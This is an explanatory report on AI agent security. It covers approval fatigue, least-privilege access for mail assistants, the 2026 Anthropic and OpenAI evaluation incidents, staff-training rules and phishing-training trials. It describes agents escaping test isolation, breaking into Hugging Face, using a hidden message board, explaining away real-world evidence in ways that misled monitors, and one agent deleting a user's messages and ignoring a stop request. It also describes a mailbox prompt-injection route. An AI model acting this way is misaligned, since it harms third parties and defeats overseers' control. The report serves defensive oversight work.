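In Anthropic's comparison of human testers with an automatic classifier, the testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. If one request in 500 were dangerous, an employee who answers 100 requests a day would see one every working week. At the testers' average rate, the employee would approve about six out of seven of these dangerous requests.

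Anthropic sells the product and published the comparison to justify making the classifier the default, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The classifier also missed 11% of the commands. Still, the comparison adds figures to the earlier warning from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that tired approvers let unsafe actions through.

Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through single requests. Another possibility is that plans differ more often from what users wanted. Either way, users seem more willing to reject a plan than one of the many single requests they see in a day.

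In the independent, self-funded study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

One group of 34 people, who had to approve or deny each of an agent's actions, approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since 30 of the 34 let the agent ring the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32%. But 12 of the 34 let the agent read private messages, and 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

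Another group of 35 first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of actions beyond the task, compared with about 60% in the group that decided every action separately.

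Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why the rules did worse. The sessions were also short and touched no real accounts. However, the few "never" rules worked as intended, because they left people nothing to decide while busy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what people want. A company should reserve approval requests for the few actions that matter and decide in advance what an agent may never do.

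### One folder or the whole mailbox

An agent that an employee connects to an account usually acts with that employee's permissions, so it can open every file the employee can, including many unrelated to the task.

Suppose an employee wants a warning before contracts expire. Assistant A can read one folder of 40 contracts, which only the legal department can edit, and shows its reminders on the employee's screen. Assistant B can read the employee's whole mailbox of 30,000 messages and send mail in the employee's name.

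| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| What it could reveal | 40 contracts, to someone who can already open them | 30,000 messages, to any address |
| Who can put text in front of it | The legal department | Anyone who knows the employee's address |
| Likely result of a misunderstanding | A missing or wrong reminder | A wrong or confidential email to a customer |
| Repair | Correct the reminder | Apologise; nobody can reliably recall the email |

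B's two permissions can also expose the employee's other accounts, because many services let people reset a forgotten password by email. An attacker who gets an instruction into the mailbox could request a reset and have the assistant forward the link.

B is more convenient because it would find a contract that a supplier had emailed and nobody had filed, which A would miss. But the company doesn't have to choose between the two. It can sort mail with contracts into a separate folder and let the assistant read only that folder. It can also let the assistant write drafts and leave the sending to the employee. If somebody needs the assistant to search the whole mailbox for one afternoon, that access should end the same evening.

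Telling an agent to be careful doesn't limit its access. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. If its access hadn't allowed it to delete messages, it couldn't have done this, however it interpreted her instruction.

Companies also need to be wary of software that enforces permissions by guessing what a tool does. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort tools into categories from their names and descriptions, and then applied the user's rules. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Withholding the permission in the mail system itself is safer.

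An agent should have its own account where the product allows it. If it uses the employee's login, the logs may not show whether the agent or the employee sent an email, and revoking the agent's access also disrupts the employee's.

### Tests that reached real systems

Developers who test what a model can do in a cyberattack often run it without the safeguards that customers get, so the test environment has to contain whatever the model does. In 2026, test environments at both Anthropic and OpenAI failed to do this.

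On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and neither company had noticed.

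Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. It went through 141,006 test runs, stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day and found the three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected anything themselves.

The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic in a letter because the earliest of these incidents, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August, while collecting records for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed even longer. It was in records that the company's first search had missed.

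Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, since the models had described the real internet as a simulation. It later found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had taken reckless actions to complete their task. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model wrote. An agent's own explanation of a mistake is a lead for investigators to check against the logs. It can also mislead monitoring software. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the reasoning in the most serious case misled them into classifying the situation as one where nothing real was at stake.

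At OpenAI, agents got around the controls that were meant to isolate them and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's own account, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer OpenAI technical report, shows how many chances its staff had to react:

- **Late May.** An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
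- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace the activity to a test but advise that the run need not stop.
- **5 July.** Responders investigate an outage, find that someone has taken over an internal service, and rebuild it. The leaders of the response don't realise what the message board means, and tests resume on 7 July.
- **11 to 13 July.** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
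- **17 July.** Hugging Face has disclosed an attack, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected.
- **19 and 20 July.** Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and discover that its own agents were probably the attackers.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI already used monitors to read its models' reasoning during other work, but had not applied them to these tests. In hindsight, it believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, the people who received the 27 June alert let the test continue.

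OpenAI also commissioned an outside analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff saw in May and June.

### What the developers changed

Under OpenAI's new rule, the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June staff on call would have needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also defining who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, so that engineers don't have to work this out during an overnight alert.

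Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the practices Anthropic now follows and requires of partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

| Practice | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Check the isolation before every evaluation | Anthropic and Irregular had each relied on a setting that was wrong |
| Write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and list the permitted targets | A statement that there is no internet access misleads the model if it is false |
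| Confirm that each task has a solution | Agents with an impossible task tend to look for a way outside the test |
| Monitor each run live, and end it and alert a person if the model leaves its scope | Anthropic had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards |

OpenAI's experience supports the third practice. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

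Checking the isolation would not have prevented every incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In a test like that, testers have to rely on clear limits and live monitoring.

Live monitoring depends on people taking the alerts seriously. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer. The company is tightening its rules for dismissing warnings.

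Many companies will try out an agent before they give it to staff. Anyone who tests a mail assistant on a copy of a real mailbox should first make sure the assistant can't email the real customers in that mailbox, and should know who is allowed to switch it off.

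## What do laws and standards require staff to be taught?

The most detailed requirements for teaching staff about attacks on AI are in a voluntary standard. Laws mostly require a secure system or some effort to educate staff, and leave employers to decide what to teach.

### The first principle of the ETSI standard

ETSI adopted its baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The first of the standard's 13 principles, raising awareness of AI security threats and risks, has five provisions.

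| Provision | Verb | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-1 | Shall | Include AI security in its cybersecurity training, and review and update that content regularly, for example when a substantial new threat emerges |
| 5.1.1-1.1 | Shall | Tailor the AI security training to the roles and responsibilities of staff |
| 5.1.1-2 | Shall | Require all staff to stay aware of the latest AI-related threats and vulnerabilities, and of proposed remedies where these exist |
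| 5.1.1-2.1 | Should | Spread these updates through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters |
| 5.1.1-2.2 | Shall | Train developers in secure coding and system design for AI |

"Shall" marks a requirement of the standard and "should" a recommendation, though neither word creates a legal duty. A company can still claim to follow the standard if it sends its updates only by email, but not if it gives its programmers the same course as everybody else.

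The principle applies primarily to developers, system operators and data custodians. End-users don't have to organise training, but they receive it because the provisions cover all staff. A firm that only runs a chatbot it bought is a system operator, so the principle applies to it. The standard is not meant for academics who build AI systems only for research and will never deploy them.

The second provision, on tailoring, probably takes the most work to meet. A yearly video for the whole company could meet the first provision if the company regularly reviewed and updated it, but it would not meet the second. The second provision also refers to staff members' roles in general, not just to the standard's stakeholder groups, so it can cover recruiters too.

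The third provision is hard to follow literally. An accountant can't keep up with the latest vulnerabilities in tool servers and would gain little by trying. A sensible reading is that the company should tell accountants about the few developments that change what they should do.

Several later provisions give staff more to learn, although they don't mention training:

- If developers can't resolve a security threat, they have to inform the system operators, who have to inform the end-users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so everyone who uses an assistant should hear that outsiders can manipulate it.
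- System operators have to explain to end-users where and how their data will be used, accessed and stored. This includes whether the developer will train on it and whether employees or partners will read it.
- System operators have to give guidance on appropriate use, including the system's limitations and the ways it can fail.
- Developers and system operators have to create, test and maintain a plan for handling incidents. Testing it properly means that the people named in the plan practise their part.

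Encouraging employees to report security risks is only recommended. This seems too weak, because an employee's report may often be the only sign that an AI assistant has done something nobody requested.

The standard doesn't specify how long training should last, how often it should be repeated, whether staff must be tested, or what counts as proof. It refers to a separate ETSI document on assessing conformity and to a guide with examples that help turn the provisions into courses. A firm of ten people and a large bank can therefore use the same text, but two companies can also claim to follow the standard with very different training. A buyer could ask a supplier that makes this claim to show its developers' course and the date it was last revised.

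### How a British code became a European standard

The provisions come almost word for word from the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025. The government consulted on its plans between May and August 2024 and reports that 80% of respondents endorsed them, with support for individual principles ranging from 83% to 90%. Respondents were not a random sample of employers, and supporting a principle takes much less work than running the courses.

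The government intended from the start to take the code to ETSI, which published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European standard in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. This deadline does not oblige any company to train its staff.

The European Commission requests harmonised standards to support particular laws, and companies that follow one are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The ETSI standard EN 304 223 does not appear to have this status under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Estonia's standards catalogue lists "None" under directives or regulations for its edition of the standard. A company can use the standard to organise its training, but doing so probably does not create a presumption that it complies with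 the Act.

The provisions can still bind a company through a contract. ETSI recommends that developers and system operators make sure their outside providers follow the standard. If a bank writes this into its contract with a chatbot supplier, the supplier must give its staff role-based training even though no law requires it.

### AI literacy under the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the AI Act requires providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures on their staff's AI literacy. Providers develop AI systems, or have them developed, and supply them under their own name. A deployer is any organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The company whose employee asked a chatbot about the printing contract is a deployer, however small it is. The Act can also apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use the output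 of its AI system.

In July 2026 the EU changed this duty through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints both versions of Article 4:

| | Before the Omnibus | Since the Omnibus |
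|---|---|---|
| Duty | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Required level | "Sufficient", with no further definition | No guarantee of any specific level for any individual |
| People covered | Staff and others who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf | The same |
| What to take into account | People's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and those on whom the system is used | The same |
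| Help from public bodies | None in this article | The Commission publishes practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board adopts recommendations |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two reasons for weakening the duty: strict obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and they create extra work, particularly for smaller companies. It also says AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of the obligations and potential sanctions. But companies that already treat it as a priority hardly needed the law, so the weaker duty matters mostly for companies that don't.

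The old version of the law never defined "sufficient", so a small firm could not tell whether it had done enough. It also required companies only to do their best, so the practical difference may be smaller than it looks. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) concludes that the law now demands measures but no specific outcome. An employer still breaks the rule by doing nothing, but not just because an employee learned little from a suitable course.

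The Act is less clear about whether the course has to cover security. It defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition doesn't mention attacks, so an employer could argue that a course on biased answers and invented facts is enough. But the employer also has to consider the context of use. For someone who connects an agent to a mailbox, hidden instructions in emails are one of the most obvious risks, and a course for that person would be difficult to defend if it left them out. The Commission's practical examples may settle some of these questions.

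Article 4's literacy duty may also not cover staff who test an unreleased agent in a simulated network. The Act excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before it goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Yet tests in simulated networks have reached real systems, and staff mistakes in them can affect other companies.

### Attacks on high-risk systems

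Article 15 goes into more detail about attacks but applies only to high-risk AI systems. These generally include systems that select job applicants, such as the CV-scoring tool that an applicant could manipulate with hidden text. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires such systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers have to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks of these kinds:

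- Data poisoning.
- Model poisoning, meaning tampering with ready-made components used in training.
- Inputs designed to make the model err.
- Attacks on confidentiality.
- Attacks that exploit flaws in the model.

Article 15 does not require providers to train staff. A provider would struggle to detect data poisoning without people who understand it, but it may train its own developers, hire specialists or pay another company. The article also does not mention prompt injection by name. However, the hidden text in a CV fits its description of an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake, so a provider has good reason to include prompt injection in its developers' training.

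The Omnibus also extends providers' deadlines to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported these dates while the change was still under negotiation.

A harmonised standard for Article 15 may eventually give developers a more definite list of what to learn. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing it at the Commission's request to support the cybersecurity part of the article, and they published a draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), in May. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a section on threats to generative AI. For each of the main attacks, it sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it, followed by requirements for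 tests and documentation.

None of the main sections of the draft standard prEN 18282 is about staff training. An annex of recommendations covers organisational controls, including bringing AI into the company's existing system for managing information security. The draft will probably affect training mainly indirectly, because developers will have to learn how to carry out and document its measures. The text may still change. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of Germany's public consultation on it, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) lists it as not yet harmonised.

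### Insiders at the largest developers

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause harm across the EU. Their providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*), but the article doesn't specify what staff should learn.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models calls for staff training, but signing it is optional. Providers have had a legal duty to protect their models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider can show that it complies by following the Code's security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains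 that providers may choose other ways.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists background checks and training in recognising and reporting insider threats among the Code's measures against insiders. Such training would be useful to people like the intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge. The Code also includes sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. These also help against insider threats, because a model with access to internal systems can do some of the damage that a dishonest employee could.

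A signatory that departs from one of the listed security measures has to explain how its alternative achieves the same aim. The explanation goes in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. A provider that decides against the insider-threat training could therefore have to defend that decision to a regulator, whereas ETSI's standard has no comparable requirement.

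The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also commits signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and gives examples of what would indicate one:

- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the company's safety framework.
- Staff actually use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
- The company informs workers every year about its policy for protecting whistleblowers.
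- Nobody suffers retaliation for giving the authorities information about systemic risks that they have good reason to believe.

These are examples, so a signatory doesn't have to run the survey, but they come closer than anything in the ETSI standard to checking what staff know and do. The second question would have been useful to ask at OpenAI in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Signatories also commit to reporting serious incidents. Each report must cover the incident's start and end dates, the chain of events, and a root-cause analysis that includes the relevant model outputs and the inputs that produced them. Restarting a faulty run too soon could destroy this evidence, so on-call staff need to learn which records to save before they shut the run down.

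### The United States

American rules on this subject apply only to particular organisations. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year requires the Department of Defense to add the security challenges of AI to the annual cybersecurity training of its military and civilian staff. It is one of the few laws that directly require training on the subject.

New York's Department of Financial Services has a cybersecurity regulation that requires the state's banks, insurers and other financial firms it regulates to train all staff at least once a year. The training must cover social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over information or access. In October 2024 the department published guidance on applying the regulation to AI. Much of the guidance concerns attacks that use AI, such as deepfake calls, but it also advises firms to train the relevant staff in defending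 any AI systems the firm deploys. If staff are allowed to use AI applications, it advises firms to teach them how to write queries without disclosing non-public information.

The guidance imposes no new requirements. The yearly training is compulsory, and the regulator advises banks to include the AI topics in it. A bank that ignored this advice would still take a risk, because it would have to explain to the regulator why its training left out a threat the regulator had described.

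California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. The law does not require a security course, but developers must inform employees of their rights as whistleblowers.

NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework includes training for all staff and for people in specialised roles, and the profile adds considerations specific to AI. Both are voluntary. The profile covers attacks that use AI as well as attacks on AI systems, so a trainer using it to plan lessons has to separate the two.

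### Duties and advice side by side

| Text | Force | Who it applies to | What it means for staff training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Measures to support AI literacy; no required level and no explicit mention of security |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI systems | None required, but developers need to understand the listed attacks |
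| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | None specified |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Binding | Department of Defense | AI content in the annual cybersecurity training |
| New York financial cybersecurity regulation | Binding | Financial firms regulated by the state | Yearly cybersecurity training for all staff |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Developers of the most advanced models | Information on whistleblower rights; no security course |
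| EU Code of Practice, security chapter | Optional way to comply with Article 55 | Providers that sign it | Training on insider threats, or a justified alternative |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Developers, system operators and data custodians | AI security training by role, awareness for all staff, secure design for developers |
| UK Code of Practice | Voluntary | Same groups | Nearly the same as ETSI |
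| New York guidance of October 2024 | Advice | Same firms as the regulation | Defending AI systems; keeping confidential information out of queries |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary draft | Any organisation | AI considerations for general and specialised training |
| CEN and CENELEC draft | Draft | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | No section on training; developers would need to learn the measures |

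For an ordinary European company that uses a chatbot, only the first row is a binding duty to educate staff about AI, though data protection law and industry rules may add others. Such a company will probably exceed the requirements of Article 4 if it bases its training on the ETSI provisions and also covers risks that don't involve attackers, such as biased answers.

### Comparing the rules with practice

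A company can check its training against these texts by recording which course staff in each role took, what the course covered and when it was last revised. An attendance list alone may help show that an employer took some measure under Article 4, but it doesn't show that the training suited anyone's role.

Surveys of how many workers have had AI training are also hard to interpret. Employees may answer "yes" after learning to write better prompts but nothing about security, or "no" because they have forgotten a five-minute video. The exact question therefore matters as much as the percentage. So does the sponsor, since a company that sells courses benefits from a finding that most workers haven't had training.

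Even an accurate percentage of trained staff can hide the most important gap in training. Suppose 950 of a company's 1,000 employees have watched the same video on AI threats, but none of its 50 programmers has had a lesson in secure design for AI. In a survey, 95% of staff would count as having had AI security training. The company would still fail to meet at least two of the four "shall" provisions in ETSI's first principle, and the untrained programmers would be deciding what its agents can access.

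## Does security training change what people do?

Employees may take the right security course and behave no differently afterwards. The best evidence on this concerns phishing, because employers can test it cheaply by sending staff fake phishing emails and counting how many people click. Many employers also use embedded training, which takes anyone who clicks to a web page that explains the mistake.

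### Four trials at work

Four large trials randomly assigned employees to trained or untrained groups and compared them at their normal work. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) studied a US hospital system. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reported a shorter follow-up trial at a large Swiss company. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied staff at a US financial technology firm.

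| Trial | Staff and duration | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 people, 8 months, one email a month | Four versions of a page that appeared after a click; the untrained group saw an error message | Trained staff clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer emails |
| Lain and colleagues, 2021 | 14,733 people, 15 months, 8 emails | A page after each mistake, which people could ignore | 3,593 clicks in the trained half, 3,087 in the untrained half |
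| Lain and colleagues, 2024 | 4,554 people, 6 weeks, 3 emails | A page at once or the next day, with or without rewards or a threat of compulsory training | Fewer trained people fell for all three emails |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 people, one email each within three months of training | Compulsory videos, with or without exercises | 10.5% of trained and 9.8% of untrained staff clicked, a difference that could easily be chance |

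The hospital trial gives the clearest estimate of a training page's effect, because it had thousands of untrained staff and sent every group the same emails. For every 1,000 emails, trained staff clicked about 17 fewer times than untrained staff. The content of the email mattered much more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked in a message about resetting an Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about the vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once.

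The hospital also required a yearly online security course. Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked, and people who had finished it within the past month did no better than people who were overdue. Since everyone had to take the course, this comparison had no untrained group, and it would also show no link if the course protected people for years. Such lasting protection seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that what people learn from these courses fades within months. If the course takes an hour, 20,000 employees together spend about 11 working years on it annually.

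The trial at the financial firm provides weaker evidence than its title suggests. Regulation required the firm to train nearly everyone, so the untrained group had only 462 people. With so few people, the difference in click rates has a margin of error of almost three percentage points either way. The trial can't rule out a benefit as large as the one at the hospital.

Rozema and Davis also found tentative evidence that training helps against the most convincing emails. Training appeared to be nine to ten points more protective on hard emails than on easy ones, partly because trained staff seemed to click on easy emails more often than untrained staff did. If the firm distributed the emails evenly, only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard one, so another trial would have to confirm the pattern.

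### What people take from a training page

At the hospital, more than half of the visits to a training page ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. The page also reached only staff who had just clicked on an email, about one person in ten in a typical month. Many of the others clicked on a later one.

Two of the four versions of the page asked people questions about an example email. Across both, people who had finished the questions at least once had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had received them but never finished. They may have learned something, or they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think learning is more likely, because people who finished a page of plain advice did no better than those who left it. But they can't be sure, because people were not randomly assigned to finish.

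In the 2024 trial, Lain and colleagues concluded that a training page works mainly as a reminder that phishing exists. Among people who had fallen for at least one email, 7.9% of the untrained group (about ten people) submitted login details to all three fake websites, compared with 0.7% (one person) of the group that saw the page. Another group got a message instead of the training page, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. This group submitted login details about as rarely as the trained group and clicked on fewer emails. Each employee's manager also received the message, so embarrassment may have played a part as well as the reminder.

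In the 15-month trial, people in the group with the training page clicked more often than people in the group without it, and 801 of them clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other group. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and 40% chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have clicked more because they thought the company had just stopped a real attack, but only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is much less certain than the increase in clicks.

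Staff who click on a fake phishing email and then see a training page may become more likely to click on the next one. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed the records of 19,341 university staff over 17 campaigns of fake emails. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the others. Much of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or technical skills. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

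This effect largely disappeared when the page explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails. But each campaign used a different email as well as a different page, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the page.

### Why other studies find larger effects

A meta-analysis by Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled the results of 69 studies of cybersecurity training for end-users and found a much larger effect than the trials above did. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individuals vary).

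For knowledge and attitudes, *d* was 1.02. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would score higher than about 85% of untrained people. For behaviour, *d* was only 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true average effect could be zero.

The hospital result is small even next to that second figure. Training multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.905, and a standard formula converts this to *d*:

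|ln 0.905| × √3 ÷ π ≈ 0.06

Part of the explanation is that many studies measure knowledge. An employee taking a phishing quiz knows that some of the emails are traps, but isn't looking for one when clearing an inbox before a meeting. Julia Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that "we have become extremely good at changing these precursors to behaviour", but not at changing the behaviour itself.

Volunteers pay more attention to training than a whole workforce does. Ho and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Sheng and others in which participants spent 15 minutes on training, while most hospital staff spent less than 30 seconds. People also do best when they are tested on the same afternoon as the training. In some of the earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, quiz scores had fallen back to their starting level after four to five months, and in a study by Zhang the gain was gone after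 one month.

Some workplace studies had no untrained group. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December would see clicks fall from 31% to 2%, even if nobody had learned anything.

The meta-analysis also covers only studies found by its last search in August 2023, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*. Three of the four trials above came out later and found small effects or none, so an updated average effect on behaviour might well be lower.

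### When one mistake is enough

Suppose an attacker emails 100 employees, each of whom has an independent 10% chance of falling for the message. The formula for repeated injection attempts gives a 99.997% chance that at least one of them does. If training cuts the failure rate to 8%, a slightly better result than the hospital's, the chance is still 99.976%.

It would fall to 50% only if the failure rate were about 0.7%, but even the least successful email at the hospital fooled 1.8% of recipients.

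Training still has some value in this example. The expected number of victims falls from ten to eight, which leaves fewer passwords to reset. An attacker who writes to only five people has a 34% chance of succeeding instead of 41%. But when a single stolen password opens the whole network, an improvement of two percentage points provides almost no protection.

Technical measures can do more. In the 15-month trial, the company put a short warning above some of the fake emails. People clicked 1,427 times in the groups that saw it and 3,964 times in equally large groups without a warning. A longer warning that listed the suspicious features did not work significantly better. But the company put these warnings only on its fake emails. In everyday use, they would also appear on harmless mail, and people might learn to ignore them.

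Ho and colleagues recommend hardware security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Both can protect an employee who has already clicked a phishing link.

### The case for faster reporting

A phishing attack can succeed if only one person makes a mistake, but a single report, if it arrives early enough, lets the security team delete the email from the other inboxes and block the website. If each of 100 recipients has a 10% chance of reporting the email, the team will almost certainly receive at least one report.

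In the 15-month trial, about 10% of reports arrived within 5 minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. If each recipient has a 10% chance of reporting and one report in ten comes within 5 minutes, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients reports within 5 minutes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If each recipient has a 20% chance of reporting, it rises to 87%.

Reporting rates differ widely between organisations. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 50,000 Walmart employees, found more than twice as many reports as clicks.

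| Workforce | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| University (Hydari and colleagues) | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| Financial technology firm (Rozema and Davis) | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Company in the 15-month trial (Lain and colleagues) | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Walmart (Jacobs and colleagues) | 7.2% | 16.8% |

The emails differed, and about two-thirds of those in the 15-month trial carried a warning, so the table can't show which workforce is best. It does show why an employer should track both click and report rates. A low click rate may only mean the fake emails were easy to spot or that people ignored them, while a report shows that somebody became suspicious and told the security team.

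Staff kept reporting suspicious emails at a steady rate throughout the 15-month trial. Only 68% of the reports were accurate, but the IT department could handle them because software sorted most of them and left people about 1.5 emails a day to check. In the last five months, staff reports identified 252 real phishing campaigns.

It is less clear that a course makes people report more phishing emails. At the financial firm, 9.7% of trained and 8.9% of untrained staff reported the email, again a difference that could be due to chance. An early poster on the same research, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), claimed that interactive training raised reporting by 37%, based on about 4,000 people. In the full sample, the increase was about 11% and no longer statistically significant, so the poster's figure is not reliable enough for trainers to quote.

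Training did not clearly speed up the first report either. At the financial firm, 17 email templates drew both clicks and reports, and 9 of them were reported before anyone clicked. Staff who took both the videos and the exercises did worst on this measure, but each group had too few templates for a reliable comparison.

To encourage reporting, Lain and colleagues offered a box of chocolates for a correct report in their 2024 trial, but saw no benefit. In the earlier trial, people who received a message confirming that they had caught a phishing email later reported more. But the group without confirmation included some people who had only ever reported harmless emails, which may exaggerate the effect. Confirmation messages are still cheap enough to try. The company in that trial also had a reporting button in its mail program and had advertised it to staff. An organisation without such a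 button should begin by adding one and telling staff about it.

### What carries over to AI systems

All of these trials tested phishing training, and none tested whether a course helps people recognise prompt injection or an agent that is following an attacker's instructions. Dissanayake et al. and Yan measured how well people supervise agents, but neither compared people who had taken a security course with people who hadn't. Using the phishing trials to predict how many attacks on AI a course will prevent is therefore guesswork.

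A course on spotting injected instructions will probably do even less than a course on spotting phishing. The target of a phishing email can see it, check the sender's address and hover over the link, whereas EchoLeak could work without the victim opening the email. Even when an agent's mistake is visible, people who are short of time often miss it.

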